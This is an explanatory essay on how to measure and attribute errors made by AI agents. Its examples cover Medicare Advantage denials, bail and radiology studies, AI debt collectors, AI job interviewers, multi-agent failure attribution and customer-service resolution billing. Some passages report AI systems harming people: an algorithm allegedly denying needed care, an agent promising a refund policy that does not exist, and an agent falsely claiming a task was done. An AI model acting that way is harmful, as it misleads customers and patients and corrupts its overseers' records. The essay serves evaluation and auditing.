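The 13% also depends on the standard used to judge denials. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first, a condition that Medicare's rules don't contain. The agency that runs Medicare let insurers add their own criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict Medicare's, but its guidance was too vague for the HHS Office of Inspector General to say whether such denials were permitted. A rule that took effect in June 2023 required insurers to follow the same criteria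 as traditional Medicare. The same denial could therefore count as acceptable in 2019 and as an error in 2024, so an auditor who compares two versions of an agent needs to judge both by the same standard.

The sampling method is useful for auditing agents. The office sampled a smaller share of denials from insurers that had many, to spare them paperwork, and corrected for this by weighting. Each sampled denial from the two largest insurers represented about 104 denials, and each from the nine smallest about 21. A company could instead review a larger share of an agent's riskiest decisions, as long as it records each decision's chance of selection and weights the results.

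The office's reviews also changed what it was measuring. Some insurers found their own mistakes while preparing files for the office and reversed the denials. The office left these reversals out of the 3% because they might not have happened without the reviews.

### How much of this concerns automated decisions

None of these figures separates decisions made by software from decisions made by people. The HHS Office of Inspector General comes closest in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which gives separate results for naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes requests for insurers. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing care and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients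 appealed.

Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth over a naviHealth model called nH Predict. They allege that it estimates how much care a patient should need and leads the company to cut off payment too early. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the model has a 90% error rate and cites as proof of its inaccuracy that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If the reversal and appeal rates were right, and every reversal corrected an error, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. However, the 0.2% figure comes from a study of marketplace plans, and Medicare Advantage patients appeal far more often.

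UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and notes that the court has dismissed most of the original claims. The company's internal records may provide more evidence than the appeals can. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to disclose documents on whether it designed the algorithm to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's page for the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

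Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) says a Senate committee obtained documents showing that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose each year while the company was introducing automated processes. The rise doesn't show that automation caused the extra denials or that they were wrong. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI. Those counts are missing now, but even with them, someone would still have to review a sample of the decisions to estimate how many were wrong.

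Random review may work especially well for automated decisions, because software tends to repeat its mistakes. In a separate sample of denied payments, the HHS Office of Inspector General asked an insurer about one $108 physical therapy bill. The insurer found that its system had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic, and that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

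### When the decision hides the outcome

An unappealed denial at least leaves a file that a reviewer can check. Other decisions prevent the outcome from occurring. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing the defendant before trial.

The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions conceal the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict. A tool can look accurate on released defendants and still be wrong about those whom judges jailed, perhaps because a judge noticed something in court that was not recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such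 as placement in foster care, only for the reports they decide to investigate.

The 2017 paper addresses the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 8 of those 80 fail to return to court. To test an algorithm, the researcher has it pick the 10 defendants it considers riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, as if to jail them too. The researcher knows whether each of the remaining 80 returned to court, because the lenient judge released them all. If 4 of them failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

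This works only if the two judges see similar defendants, which is plausible when courts assign cases by schedule. It also cannot test a policy of releasing more than 90 in 100 defendants, because even the lenient judge does not release the other 10, so there is no record of what they would have done if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Some of the simulations used estimated outcomes for jailed defendants, so their results are less certain than the direct comparison between judges.

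Agents create selective labels too. If a shop's agent refuses a refund because it suspects fraud, the shop may never learn whether the customer was honest. If the agent approves the refund, the shop may later discover the fraud when the returned parcel turns out to be empty. Appeals tend to reveal the opposite kind of error, because patients may contest a wrongful denial, but hardly anyone appeals against the approval of a treatment they didn't need.

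### Missed cases of pneumonia

Doctors have long called the problem of selective labels verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test. If a doctor sends a patient home without further tests, that patient has no confirmed diagnosis.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used later medical records to find some of the pneumonia cases missed by radiologists who read chest X-rays for emergency departments in the US veterans' health system. The researchers counted a case as missed when the radiologist saw no pneumonia but the patient was diagnosed with it soon afterwards. False alarms were harder to find, because a patient who takes antibiotics for pneumonia and recovers may never have had it.

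The study could still learn about false alarms, because patients arriving at the same place and time were assigned to radiologists more or less by chance. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 80 and misses 5 cases, while the second diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15. Let S be the true number of pneumonia cases, which should be about the same in both groups. A radiologist who misses M of them correctly finds S − M, so with D diagnoses the number of false alarms is

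D − (S − M) = D + M − S.

For the two radiologists, this gives 85 − S and 135 − S false alarms. S is unknown, but it cancels out in the difference, so the second radiologist raised 50 more false alarms than the first.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed less, so some were less accurate than others. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

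A company could use the same calculation to compare two versions of a fraud-screening agent if it assigned refund requests to them at random. If one version refuses 40 more requests per 1,000 and still lets through 10 more fraudulent ones, it must be refusing 50 more honest customers, even if none of them complains. The calculation works only if missed fraud comes to light equally often for both versions. In the radiology study, likewise, a missed case might never have appeared in the data if the patient recovered without treatment or went to a hospital outside the veterans' system.

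### Who complains, and out of how many

Medicine also provides the best evidence on how much people leave unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of drug side effects never reported to official systems. The median estimate was 94% across all the studies and 85% in studies of specific serious reactions.

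The studies differed too much to support multiplying every report by a fixed number. They estimated the share of side effects that went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. At 82%, each report stands for between five and six side effects, and at 98% it stands for 50. These reports were about medicines and often came from busy doctors, so the percentages don't apply to customers of an AI agent, but a single multiplier will probably be hard to find there too.

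Reporting rates also differ between groups, so comparing complaints can show the wrong group as having more mistakes. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 5% of cases with English-speaking customers and 10% of cases with other customers. If the English speakers complain about 40% of the mistakes and the others about 10%, the company receives 20 complaints per 1,000 cases from the first group and 10 from the second. Someone who looked only at complaints would conclude that the agent makes half as many mistakes with the second group, when it actually makes twice as many.

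Appeals in traditional Medicare, the government-run program, show how large such differences can be. The figures below are KFF's for 2022, except for the last column, which is the product of the two before it.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
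| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Equipment denials look the worst by the share of appeals that succeed, but the best by the share of all denials that are reversed. People may appeal an equipment denial only when the mistake is obvious, or they may decide that the cheaper items aren't worth the trouble. Neither column measures how often the original decisions were wrong.

Interpreting a complaint count also requires knowing how many cases could have produced a complaint. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports that the China Consumers Association saw a "notable increase" in complaints involving AI customer service and other AI tools in the first half of 2026. Total complaints to the association fell by about 1%, to 985,928. The article doesn't say how many conversations AI systems handled. If complaints rose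 by 50% while conversations doubled, the complaint rate would have fallen by a quarter.

The complaints can still show what goes wrong. One customer paid a deposit on a used car after an AI representative said the price included registration and transfer fees, and a salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan ($148). A single well-documented case like this is enough to start an investigation, however many interactions there were in total.

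### Choosing a remedy

Reviewing a random sample of cases is usually the best first step when the case files contain enough to judge the decisions. The sample covers cases in which nobody reported a bad outcome, and it can include approvals as well as denials. However, the Medicare reviewers depended on records that the insurers supplied and could not rule out that some were missing.

A follow-up survey can find harm that was never reported, but people choose whether to answer. Suppose an insurer writes to the 900 patients who did not appeal. Of the 300 who reply, 60 say they went without care they needed. That is 20% of the replies, but the share of all 900 could be from 7% to 73%, depending on how many of the other 600 also went without care. The insurer can narrow this range by picking 60 of the 600 non-responders at random and telephoning until nearly all have answered. If 6 of them report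 the same problem, that suggests about 60 of the 600 had it, so the estimate for the whole group is (60 + 60) / 900, or about 13%. A survey will still miss patients who don't know that anything went wrong.

A company can calculate bounds from data it already has, and they help guard against mistaking a reversal rate for an error rate, but they are often too wide to settle a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for the harder situation in which a judge saw information that is missing from the data. It gives exact estimates only if the recorded details account for all the relevant differences between cases with and without a known outcome, and if every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome. The first condition is easier to meet for an agent than for a judge, provided the company logs everything the agent saw.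 The second condition fails if the agent always refuses a certain kind of request.

Companies can fill in these missing outcomes by randomizing some decisions. A shop could approve a random 2% of the refunds that its agent wants to refuse and see how many of the returned parcels are genuine. This reveals outcomes that refusals normally hide, but the shop will pay some fraudsters. That is reasonable for an $80 coat, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to improve its data. Where the stakes are too high, an institution can instead assign cases at random among its existing decision-makers, as in the bail and radiology studies. This gives weaker evidence but doesn't force anyone to make a decision they believe is wrong.

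## Which of the many people and systems that touched a case caused the outcome?

The last person to handle a case is often dealing with someone else's mistake, but complaints are easiest to attribute to that person because their name is on the closed file. If an AI support agent promises free return postage that the shop doesn't offer, and a human worker then takes over and refuses to pay for it, the customer will probably complain about the human worker.

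The last person to handle a case can also look worse because an earlier person or system did well. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese online lender whose AI callers chase late payments before human callers take over. Between August and October 2021, improvements to the AI raised the share of the amount due that it collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points. The human callers who took over on day 6 then collected 3 points less, so the total hardly changed. The borrowers who were easiest to persuade had already paid, which left the humans with the harder ones.

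### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose a shop sends most of its hard cases to a senior worker and most of its easy ones to a junior worker. Each handles 1,000 cases.

| | Easy cases | Repeat contacts | Hard cases | Repeat contacts | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior worker | 100 | 4% | 900 | 25% | 22.9% |
| Junior worker | 900 | 5% | 100 | 30% | 7.5% |

The senior worker does better on both easy and hard cases, yet has three times as many repeat contacts overall. To adjust for case mix, an analyst applies each worker's rates to the same set of cases. With equal numbers of each kind, the senior worker's repeat-contact rate would be 14.5% and the junior worker's 17.5%.

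This works only if the shop has recorded what makes a case hard. If the senior worker also gets the angriest customers and nobody notes their anger, the adjusted comparison is still unfair.

The analyst should also adjust only for facts that were settled before the worker or agent touched the case. If the shop measures difficulty by how angry customers are when an agent hands them to a human, an agent that angers customers will seem to have received difficult cases, and the analyst will blame the cases for harm the agent did. The Chinese lender updates each borrower's credit score daily, partly from the results of the previous day's calls. By day 6 the score already reflects how well the AI did, so Choi and colleagues used the score from day 2, when the calls begin.

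Assigning cases at random, as in the radiology study, avoids both problems because it evens out even the kinds of difficulty that nobody recorded.

### When the effect of the agent depends on the human

Even with random assignment, the effect of replacing one agent with another can depend on who else works on the case. Suppose an AI agent, A or B, starts each case and a human worker, X or Y, finishes it. The shop assigns both at random and finds these rates of repeat contact:

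| | Human worker X | Human worker Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 12% |
| Agent B | 10% | 20% |

Replacing A with B makes no difference when X finishes the case, but adds 8 points when Y does. Replacing X with Y adds 2 points after A and 10 points after B. Perhaps B's handoff notes leave out what it promised the customer, and X rereads the whole conversation while Y relies on the notes. If so, the shop could prevent most of the extra repeat contacts by improving B's notes or by getting Y to read more of the conversation.

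If A always worked with X and B always worked with Y, the shop would see only the 10% and the 20%. It could not tell whether the agent, the human or the combination was responsible, however many cases it collected.

How much worse B is than A also depends on the share of cases Y finishes. Switching to B adds 4 points on average if Y finishes half of the cases, but only 0.8 if Y finishes one in ten.

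Now suppose the shop has moved from A and X to B and Y, and a manager wants to divide the 10-point rise between the agent and the human. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such problems in 1953. Imagine making the changes one at a time, note how much each one adds, and average over every possible order:

| Order of changes | Added by the agent | Added by the human |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first (10% → 10% → 20%) | 0 | 10 |
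| Human first (10% → 12% → 20%) | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The Shapley split therefore assigns 4 points to the agent and 6 to the human. Shapley shares always add up to the total, two contributors with identical effects get equal shares, and one who never makes a difference gets nothing. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these properties that also gives consistent answers when several results are added together.

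But the split is a convention. Of the 10 points, 2 appear when only the human changes, from X to Y, and none appear when only the agent changes, from A to B. The other 8 appear only when both change. An experiment can measure those 8 points, but it can't show that half belong to each party, because all 8 disappear if the shop brings back either A or X. Shapley's rule divides them equally because it treats the two parties alike.

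The result also depends on how the manager counts the parties. Suppose B differs from A in both its model and its instructions, and the 8 points appear only when the model, the instructions and the human have all changed. If the manager counts these as three parties, each gets a third of the 8 points. The agent's two parts then account for 5.3 points and the human for 4.7. The agent now gets most of the blame instead of the human, although nothing about the cases has changed.

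For most decisions the shop needs the four rates and can ignore the split. If it has to keep both agents and both workers equally busy, pairing A with X and B with Y gives an average rate of 15%, while pairing A with Y and B with X gives 11%.

### AI debt collectors followed by humans

The experiment at the Chinese lender shows how an early actor can affect an outcome long after leaving the case. Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by borrowers who were late for the second time. It randomly assigned half of these debts to AI callers from day 2 to day 5 after the missed payment, and human callers took over on day 6. Human callers handled the other half throughout.

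Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the amount overdue, giving slightly less weight to money that arrived later. On day 2, borrowers in the AI group had repaid 9 percentage points less than those in the human group, and by day 5 the gap was 12 points. After the human callers took over, the gap shrank to 2 points on day 10 and 0.8 on day 30. A year after the missed payment, it was still 0.7 points, or about 1% of what the human group had repaid.

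Borrowers in the AI group also missed more of their later payments. Among those who still had another payment to make, 60% of the human group missed the next one, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI group. The difference was 1.3 points for the twelfth payment after the original one.

A manager reviewing an unpaid debt at the end of that year would see that human callers had handled it for all but four days of collection. Blaming the last caller would miss the AI's effect. Random assignment reveals that effect, but only as an average. Most people in the AI group who never paid would not have paid a human either, and nobody can identify those who would have.

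The experiment is less clear about what the AI did wrong. Humans made 29% more calls per borrower on day 2, so the two groups differed in more than who was speaking. But longer gaps between the AI's calls seem to explain only about 1.7 points of the 9-point difference that day. The first call a borrower answered lasted 28 seconds on average with the AI and 47 seconds with a human. Borrowers were 21 points less likely to promise the AI they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

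Choi and colleagues also checked whether any weak start does lasting damage. Borrowers whom human callers first reached on a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, but they caught up within a few days. So did borrowers who started with an inexperienced human caller. This suggests that the AI's calls did harm that a weak start alone doesn't explain. But even the weaker human callers collected far more than the AI, so an equally ineffective human might have done as much damage.

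The lender left debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding almost entirely to the AI. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below that limit with debts just above it, which humans took over by day 6. They found a gap of 9 points after a month and about 5 points after a year. Handing cases to humans therefore seems to have repaired most of the damage, though the two comparisons involve debts of very different sizes.

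These AI callers followed scripts and sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories. Today's voice agents are much more capable, so the gap may now be a different size.

### AI interviewers and human recruiters

In the debt experiment, humans took over from the AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied a closer collaboration, in which an AI agent interviewed job applicants and human recruiters decided whom to hire. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 67,056 eligible applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025, and randomly assigned each one to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

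The main comparison leaves out the applicants who had a choice:

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | +12% |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | +18% |
| Still in the job after a month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | +17% |

The last row could mean that the AI interviews led to better matches between people and jobs. It could also mean that recruiters simply made more offers, since hiring more people usually leaves more of them in the job a month later. The counts allow a rough test, because the share of applicants still employed after a month is the product of three rates: offers per applicant, starts per offer, and the share of starters who stay. Dividing each rate in the AI group by the same rate in the human group gives

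1.119 × 1.050 × 0.998 = 1.173.

About 70% of the gain comes from more offers and the rest from more starts per offer. None of it comes from starters being more likely to stay, since 82.0% of them in the human group and 81.9% in the AI group stayed for a month. The 17% figure is therefore poor evidence that the AI found people who were more likely to stay.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives a different impression. It says people who accepted an offer and started work were 6% more likely to stay if the AI had interviewed them. In the paper, the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. The article also quotes Jabarian's view that the AI interviews draw out information that "predicts real match quality".

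The number of people who started work gives that view some support. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73% of the AI group started, compared with 69% of the human group, and starting required passing further checks and completing training. The extra hires also don't seem to have been worse. At the human group's rates, the AI group would have had about 2,257 starters, of whom 1,852 would have stayed a month. It had 396 more starters than that and 320 more who stayed, so roughly 81% of the additional starters stayed a month, about the same as everyone else. If recruiters had just lowered their standards, the extra hires might have left sooner.

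Neither argument is conclusive. People who start a job are no longer a random sample of applicants. The human group also had only 763 starters, so the comparison could easily miss a 3-point difference in the share who stay. Staying for a month is also a crude measure of fit. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that only some of the hires had performance records.

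It is also unclear how much of the increase in offers came from the AI and how much from the recruiters. The AI covered a median of nine standard topics and human interviewers covered five, so recruiters may have had better information. They gave AI-led interviews higher scores, entirely by giving more middling scores and fewer low ones. The AI group did no better on the standardized tests and scored slightly lower in language.

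In the podcast discussion *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, economists Benzell and Fradkin consider whether the study's AI interviews made hiring less noisy, made it more lenient or picked out different people. Fradkin points out that recruiters chose how to use the AI's interviews, and that another firm might not have hired more people. Applicants could also talk to the AI immediately, while they were still keen, but had to wait for a human interviewer.

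The groups also differed in who judged the interviews. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted, while AI-led interviews went to a recruiter who had not taken part. Some recruiters may be harsher or less patient after conducting an interview. PSG could test this by having recruiters judge interviews that their colleagues had conducted. Without such a test, the 12% increase in offers can only be attributed to the AI and PSG's recruiters together, like the 20% rate of agent B and worker Y.

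### Paying people for a shared result

Attribution also affects how people behave when their pay depends on it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that a team cannot give all its members the right incentives by dividing up a shared result.

Suppose two workers split their team's earnings equally. One of them could save the team $10 by putting an extra $6 worth of effort into a case. The effort is worthwhile for the team, but that worker would receive only $5 of the saving and so would lose $1. Giving that worker a larger share weakens the other worker's incentive.

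In the general case, let y be the value of the team's output, and let sᵢ(y) be the payment to worker i. Workers will stop too early unless they receive all the extra value their effort creates, so each payment must rise by $1 whenever y rises by $1. But if the payments always add up to y, together they can rise by only $1, so the two conditions can't both hold when there are two or more workers.

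Holmström's solution was to let someone outside the team keep some of the money. For example, an owner could pay every worker in full if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. A worker who slacks therefore risks losing their full payment. This is harsh when luck affects the result, as it does with repeat contacts, because a careful team can miss its target.

The result applies when pay depends only on what the team achieves together. A company can do better if its records show what each person did, but employees may then manipulate the records. At the Chinese lender, a human caller who obtains a promise to pay keeps the case for longer and gets credit for the repayment if the money arrives on time. Callers therefore have a reason to record promises that borrowers never made. The lender uses AI to look for false entries, has people check them, and deducts 300 yuan for each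 one from salaries of around 5,000 yuan a month.

### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Software teams keep unusually good records of who did what. In 2005, Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published a method for tracing bugs through these records in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*. Programmers call it the SZZ algorithm, after the authors' initials. It works backwards from the repair:

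1. Find changes that fixed a bug, for example by looking for the number of a bug report in the programmer's description of the change.
2. List the lines of code that the fix deleted or altered.
3. Look up which earlier change last touched each of those lines.
4. Discard any change made after someone had reported the bug, since it could not have caused it.

The remaining changes are possible causes. Suppose a coding agent writes a rule that lets customers return goods within 30 days, although the shop's policy allows 45. A month later, a customer complains about a refused return and a programmer changes 30 to 45. SZZ looks up who last edited that line before the fix and finds the agent.

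The method can make the same mistake as a manager who blames the last person on a case. If a human worker had re-indented the file in the meantime, the basic version of SZZ would select the human. Later versions ignore changes to spacing and comments, but they may still select a programmer who moved or renamed code without affecting how it works.

SZZ also works poorly when a bug comes from missing code. If the agent left out a check for whether the customer had already received a refund, the programmer may fix the bug by only adding lines. The fix then deletes nothing, so SZZ has no old line to look up.

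Sometimes no code change introduced the bug. If the shop's policy allowed 30 days when the agent wrote the rule and the shop extended it later, the agent's code was correct at the time, but SZZ would still select it. An auditor should treat the result as a starting point and check the selected change against the policy in force on the date it was made. This check matters even more if a company wants to compare code by agents and humans over the months after it is accepted.

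### Finding the mistake in a failed run

Many AI systems consist of several agents that pass work to one another, such as one that plans, one that browses the web and one that reads files. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and step that caused the failure.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would have made the failed run succeed. A run can contain several decisive mistakes. Suppose one agent copies an order number wrongly and another skips the check that would have caught it, so that correcting either mistake would have saved the run. They choose the earliest decisive mistake, so they would blame the agent that copied the number. This rule is as much a convention as Shapley's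 equal division. A company that assigns failures to the last agent would blame the agent that skipped the check.

The Who&When collection contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed the difficult ones. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same mistakes. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of failures. It found the exact step more often when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but still in only 14.2% of failures. On the longest logs, of about 90 to 130 steps, it almost never found the exact step.

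GPT-4o was better at naming the right agent when it knew the correct answer to the task. When it searched the log by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake, knowing the answer raised its accuracy on automatically generated systems from 30% to 44%. A late outcome could help an investigator in a similar way, as the complaint about the coat did.

Newer methods map how information and errors pass between agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that found the exact step responsible for a failure more often than the earlier methods tested, including reading the whole log at once. But every method tested was still much better at identifying the responsible agent than the exact step. This is partly because an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong action.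 The new method was also less accurate at naming the agent on some of the longer logs, perhaps because it looks for particular patterns of error and misses others.

Labels based on experts' opinions limit what these tests can show. Who&When Pro, a newer collection that *ReCast* (2026) describes, instead contains 12,326 failures with a known cause. Each was made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, however, and they can leave traces. *BLADE* (2026), which presents another method for finding mistakes, therefore removed information revealing the errors' locations from the files and tested the method on natural failures as well as inserted ones.

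Even when one cause is known, other answers may also be reasonable. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations, so a test with a single correct answer understates what language models can do. In its experiments, a model that was asked the same question many times gave a range of answers that matched the range of human experts' judgments well. An auditor may find a ranked list of suspects more useful than one name, especially if correcting any of several mistakes would have prevented the harm.

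Engineers can test a suspected mistake by rerunning the system from the point where it occurred. Because agents don't behave the same way every time, one rerun proves little. Suppose they restart a failed run 20 times with the original action and 20 times with a corrected one. If 14 of the uncorrected runs fail and only 4 of the corrected ones do, the mistake raised the chance of failure from about 20% to about 70%. It probably caused the original failure, but the run might have failed anyway. This test works for a coding task or a simulated customer, but engineers can't repeat the same conversation 40 times with a real customer.

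Mistakes in tracing individual failures matter less when a company wants to know which part of a system fails most often. In the one system that Zhang and colleagues examined this way, all three of their methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures, despite many errors on individual runs. A company could use these counts to decide which agent to improve first, then randomly assign cases to the old and new versions to test whether the new one leads to bad outcomes less often.

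## What do repeat contacts say about a customer service agent?

In customer service, repeat contacts are among the easiest late outcomes to count, because the customer brings the problem back. But companies that sell AI agents often bill by the number of cases the agent resolves, and they assume many of those cases are resolved because the customer stops replying. Two large sellers, Intercom and Zendesk, publish their rules for counting resolutions.

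### How sellers define a resolved case

Intercom charges $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the latter an assumed resolution and, according to its *Fin pricing*, waits 24 hours after Fin's last reply before counting it. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period.

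If the customer hasn't followed up after 72 hours, Zendesk has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. Since May 18, 2026, Zendesk has called a case that passes this check a "verified resolution" and one that fails it a "contained resolution". It charges only for verified resolutions.

Intercom's rule doesn't distinguish a customer who gives up from a satisfied one. Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the case to a human. The rule is less clear when a customer asks for a human and then stops replying. Sher writes in one place that asking for a human always prevents a charge, but in another that Intercom still charges if the company has set Fin to collect more information first and the customer never provides it.

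Zendesk's check should catch some of these cases. In Zendesk's example, a customer wants to cancel a flight for a refund and is told only that they can manage bookings in their account settings. A model can detect from this exchange that the customer got neither a cancellation nor a refund.

The check is weaker when the agent falsely claims to have done what the customer asked. In the case of the missing coat refund, Intercom would count a resolution, and Zendesk probably would too, because nothing in the text looks wrong. The customer complained three weeks later. Intercom would remove the charge if the customer made that complaint in the original conversation, but not if they made it by telephone. Zendesk's definition doesn't mention any correction after the 72 hours.

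Changing the definition of a resolution rate can also raise it while the agent's work stays the same. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warns customers that their rates may rise because the figure now includes contained resolutions, which used to count against it. Intercom changed the denominator. In an example from Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics*, a company has 1,000 conversations, and Fin is active in 750 and resolves 250. The old resolution rate was 250/750, or 33%. Intercom now leaves out 250 of the 750 because Fin had no chance to answer in them, so the rate becomes 250/500, or 50%, although Fin still resolves 25% of all conversations.

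### Counting the customers who come back

Some of Intercom's users wanted a measure that didn't depend on customers' silence. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (May 15, 2026), Osmundsen asked Intercom to report how often customers open a new conversation soon after a resolution. Osmundsen pointed out that even customers who confirm an answer may later find out it was wrong. Intercom marked the request as released on June 23.

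Intercom's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines the new recontact rate as the percentage of conversations that a customer started within 24 hours of a previous resolution, with other versions for 48 and 72 hours. The denominator is all conversations created in the chosen period, which makes the rate a poor measure of an agent's quality. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations in a month, its agent resolves 400 of them, and 40 of those customers start a new conversation within a day. If nobody else returns, the recontact rate is 4%, although customers came back after 10% of the conversations the agent resolved. If the company gave the agent half as many conversations, the rate would fall to about 2% with no improvement in the agent's work. To judge the agent, the company should divide the 40 returns by the 400 resolved conversations.

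The start of the counting period also matters. If Intercom records an assumed resolution only after a day of silence, a customer who opens a new chat three hours after Fin's answer comes back before there is any resolution to count from. It is unclear from the definition how Intercom treats such a customer.

Repeat contacts are harder to find when customers switch to another channel. In August 2026, evidueMaker asked on Intercom's user forum whether anyone had matched Fin's resolutions against email and telephone records (*Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*). Nobody gave a measured rate over the next three months. One participant, whose company had about 2,000 conversations a month, had done a few audits and typically found only a handful of resolutions where the customer was still struggling. Most of those customers had ignored Fin's instructions or disliked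 a correct answer, and some had gone to another channel and immediately asked for a human. The participant didn't explain how they chose the conversations, so this is weak evidence that false resolutions are rare.

Another participant described how to match later contacts to earlier resolutions. The company exports the customer's email address and the time of each resolution, then searches its other systems for contacts from the same customer within 72 hours and within seven days. It has to match by customer because conversation numbers don't carry over from chat to telephone. Someone then reads a sample of the matches to separate old problems from new ones.

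### What returns do to the workload

Every repeat contact takes up time that the company could have spent on another customer. Suppose 100 customers an hour contact a company with new problems, and a share q of all contacts leads to another contact. The first 100 contacts produce 100q returns, those produce 100q² more, and so on. The total is

100 + 100q + 100q² + … = 100 / (1 − q).

This comes to 125 contacts an hour if 20% return and 143 if 30% return. At the 38% that Ni and colleagues found in Taobao's after-sales chats, it would be 161. The number of contacts rises faster as q grows. Going from 20% to 30% adds 18 contacts an hour, while going from 60% to 70% adds 83. *Managing Response Time in a Call Routing Problem with Service Failure* (de Véricourt and Zhou, 2004) describes a large European telecom company whose customers needed to talk to more than three workers, on average, to solve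 one problem. By this formula, more than two-thirds of its calls led to another call.

The formula gives the total but not when the returns arrive. *Erlang-R* (Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum, 2014) models both. A customer in the model is either "needy" (waiting for a worker or talking to one) or "content" (away but due to return). After each contact the customer leaves for good with probability 1 − q. Otherwise the customer becomes content for a random length of time and then needy again.

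If new customers arrive at a steady rate λ and each worker can handle μ contacts an hour, the average number of busy workers is

R = λ / ((1 − q) μ).

With 100 new customers an hour, ten-minute contacts (μ = 6) and 30% returning, R is 23.8. A company needs a few more workers than R to handle random bursts of customers, and a standard rule is to add a multiple of the square root of R. Adding half the square root gives about 26 workers, and at that staffing level roughly half of all customers have to wait.

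A manager can get the same answer by treating all of a customer's contacts as one long contact, but only when demand is steady. Suppose a company emails the wrong prices to its customers and receives 1,000 extra contacts on Monday. If 30% of contacts lead to another one three days later, 300 customers return on Thursday and 90 on Sunday. A manager who used the shortcut would add enough staff on Monday for more than 1,400 extra contacts and none on Thursday.

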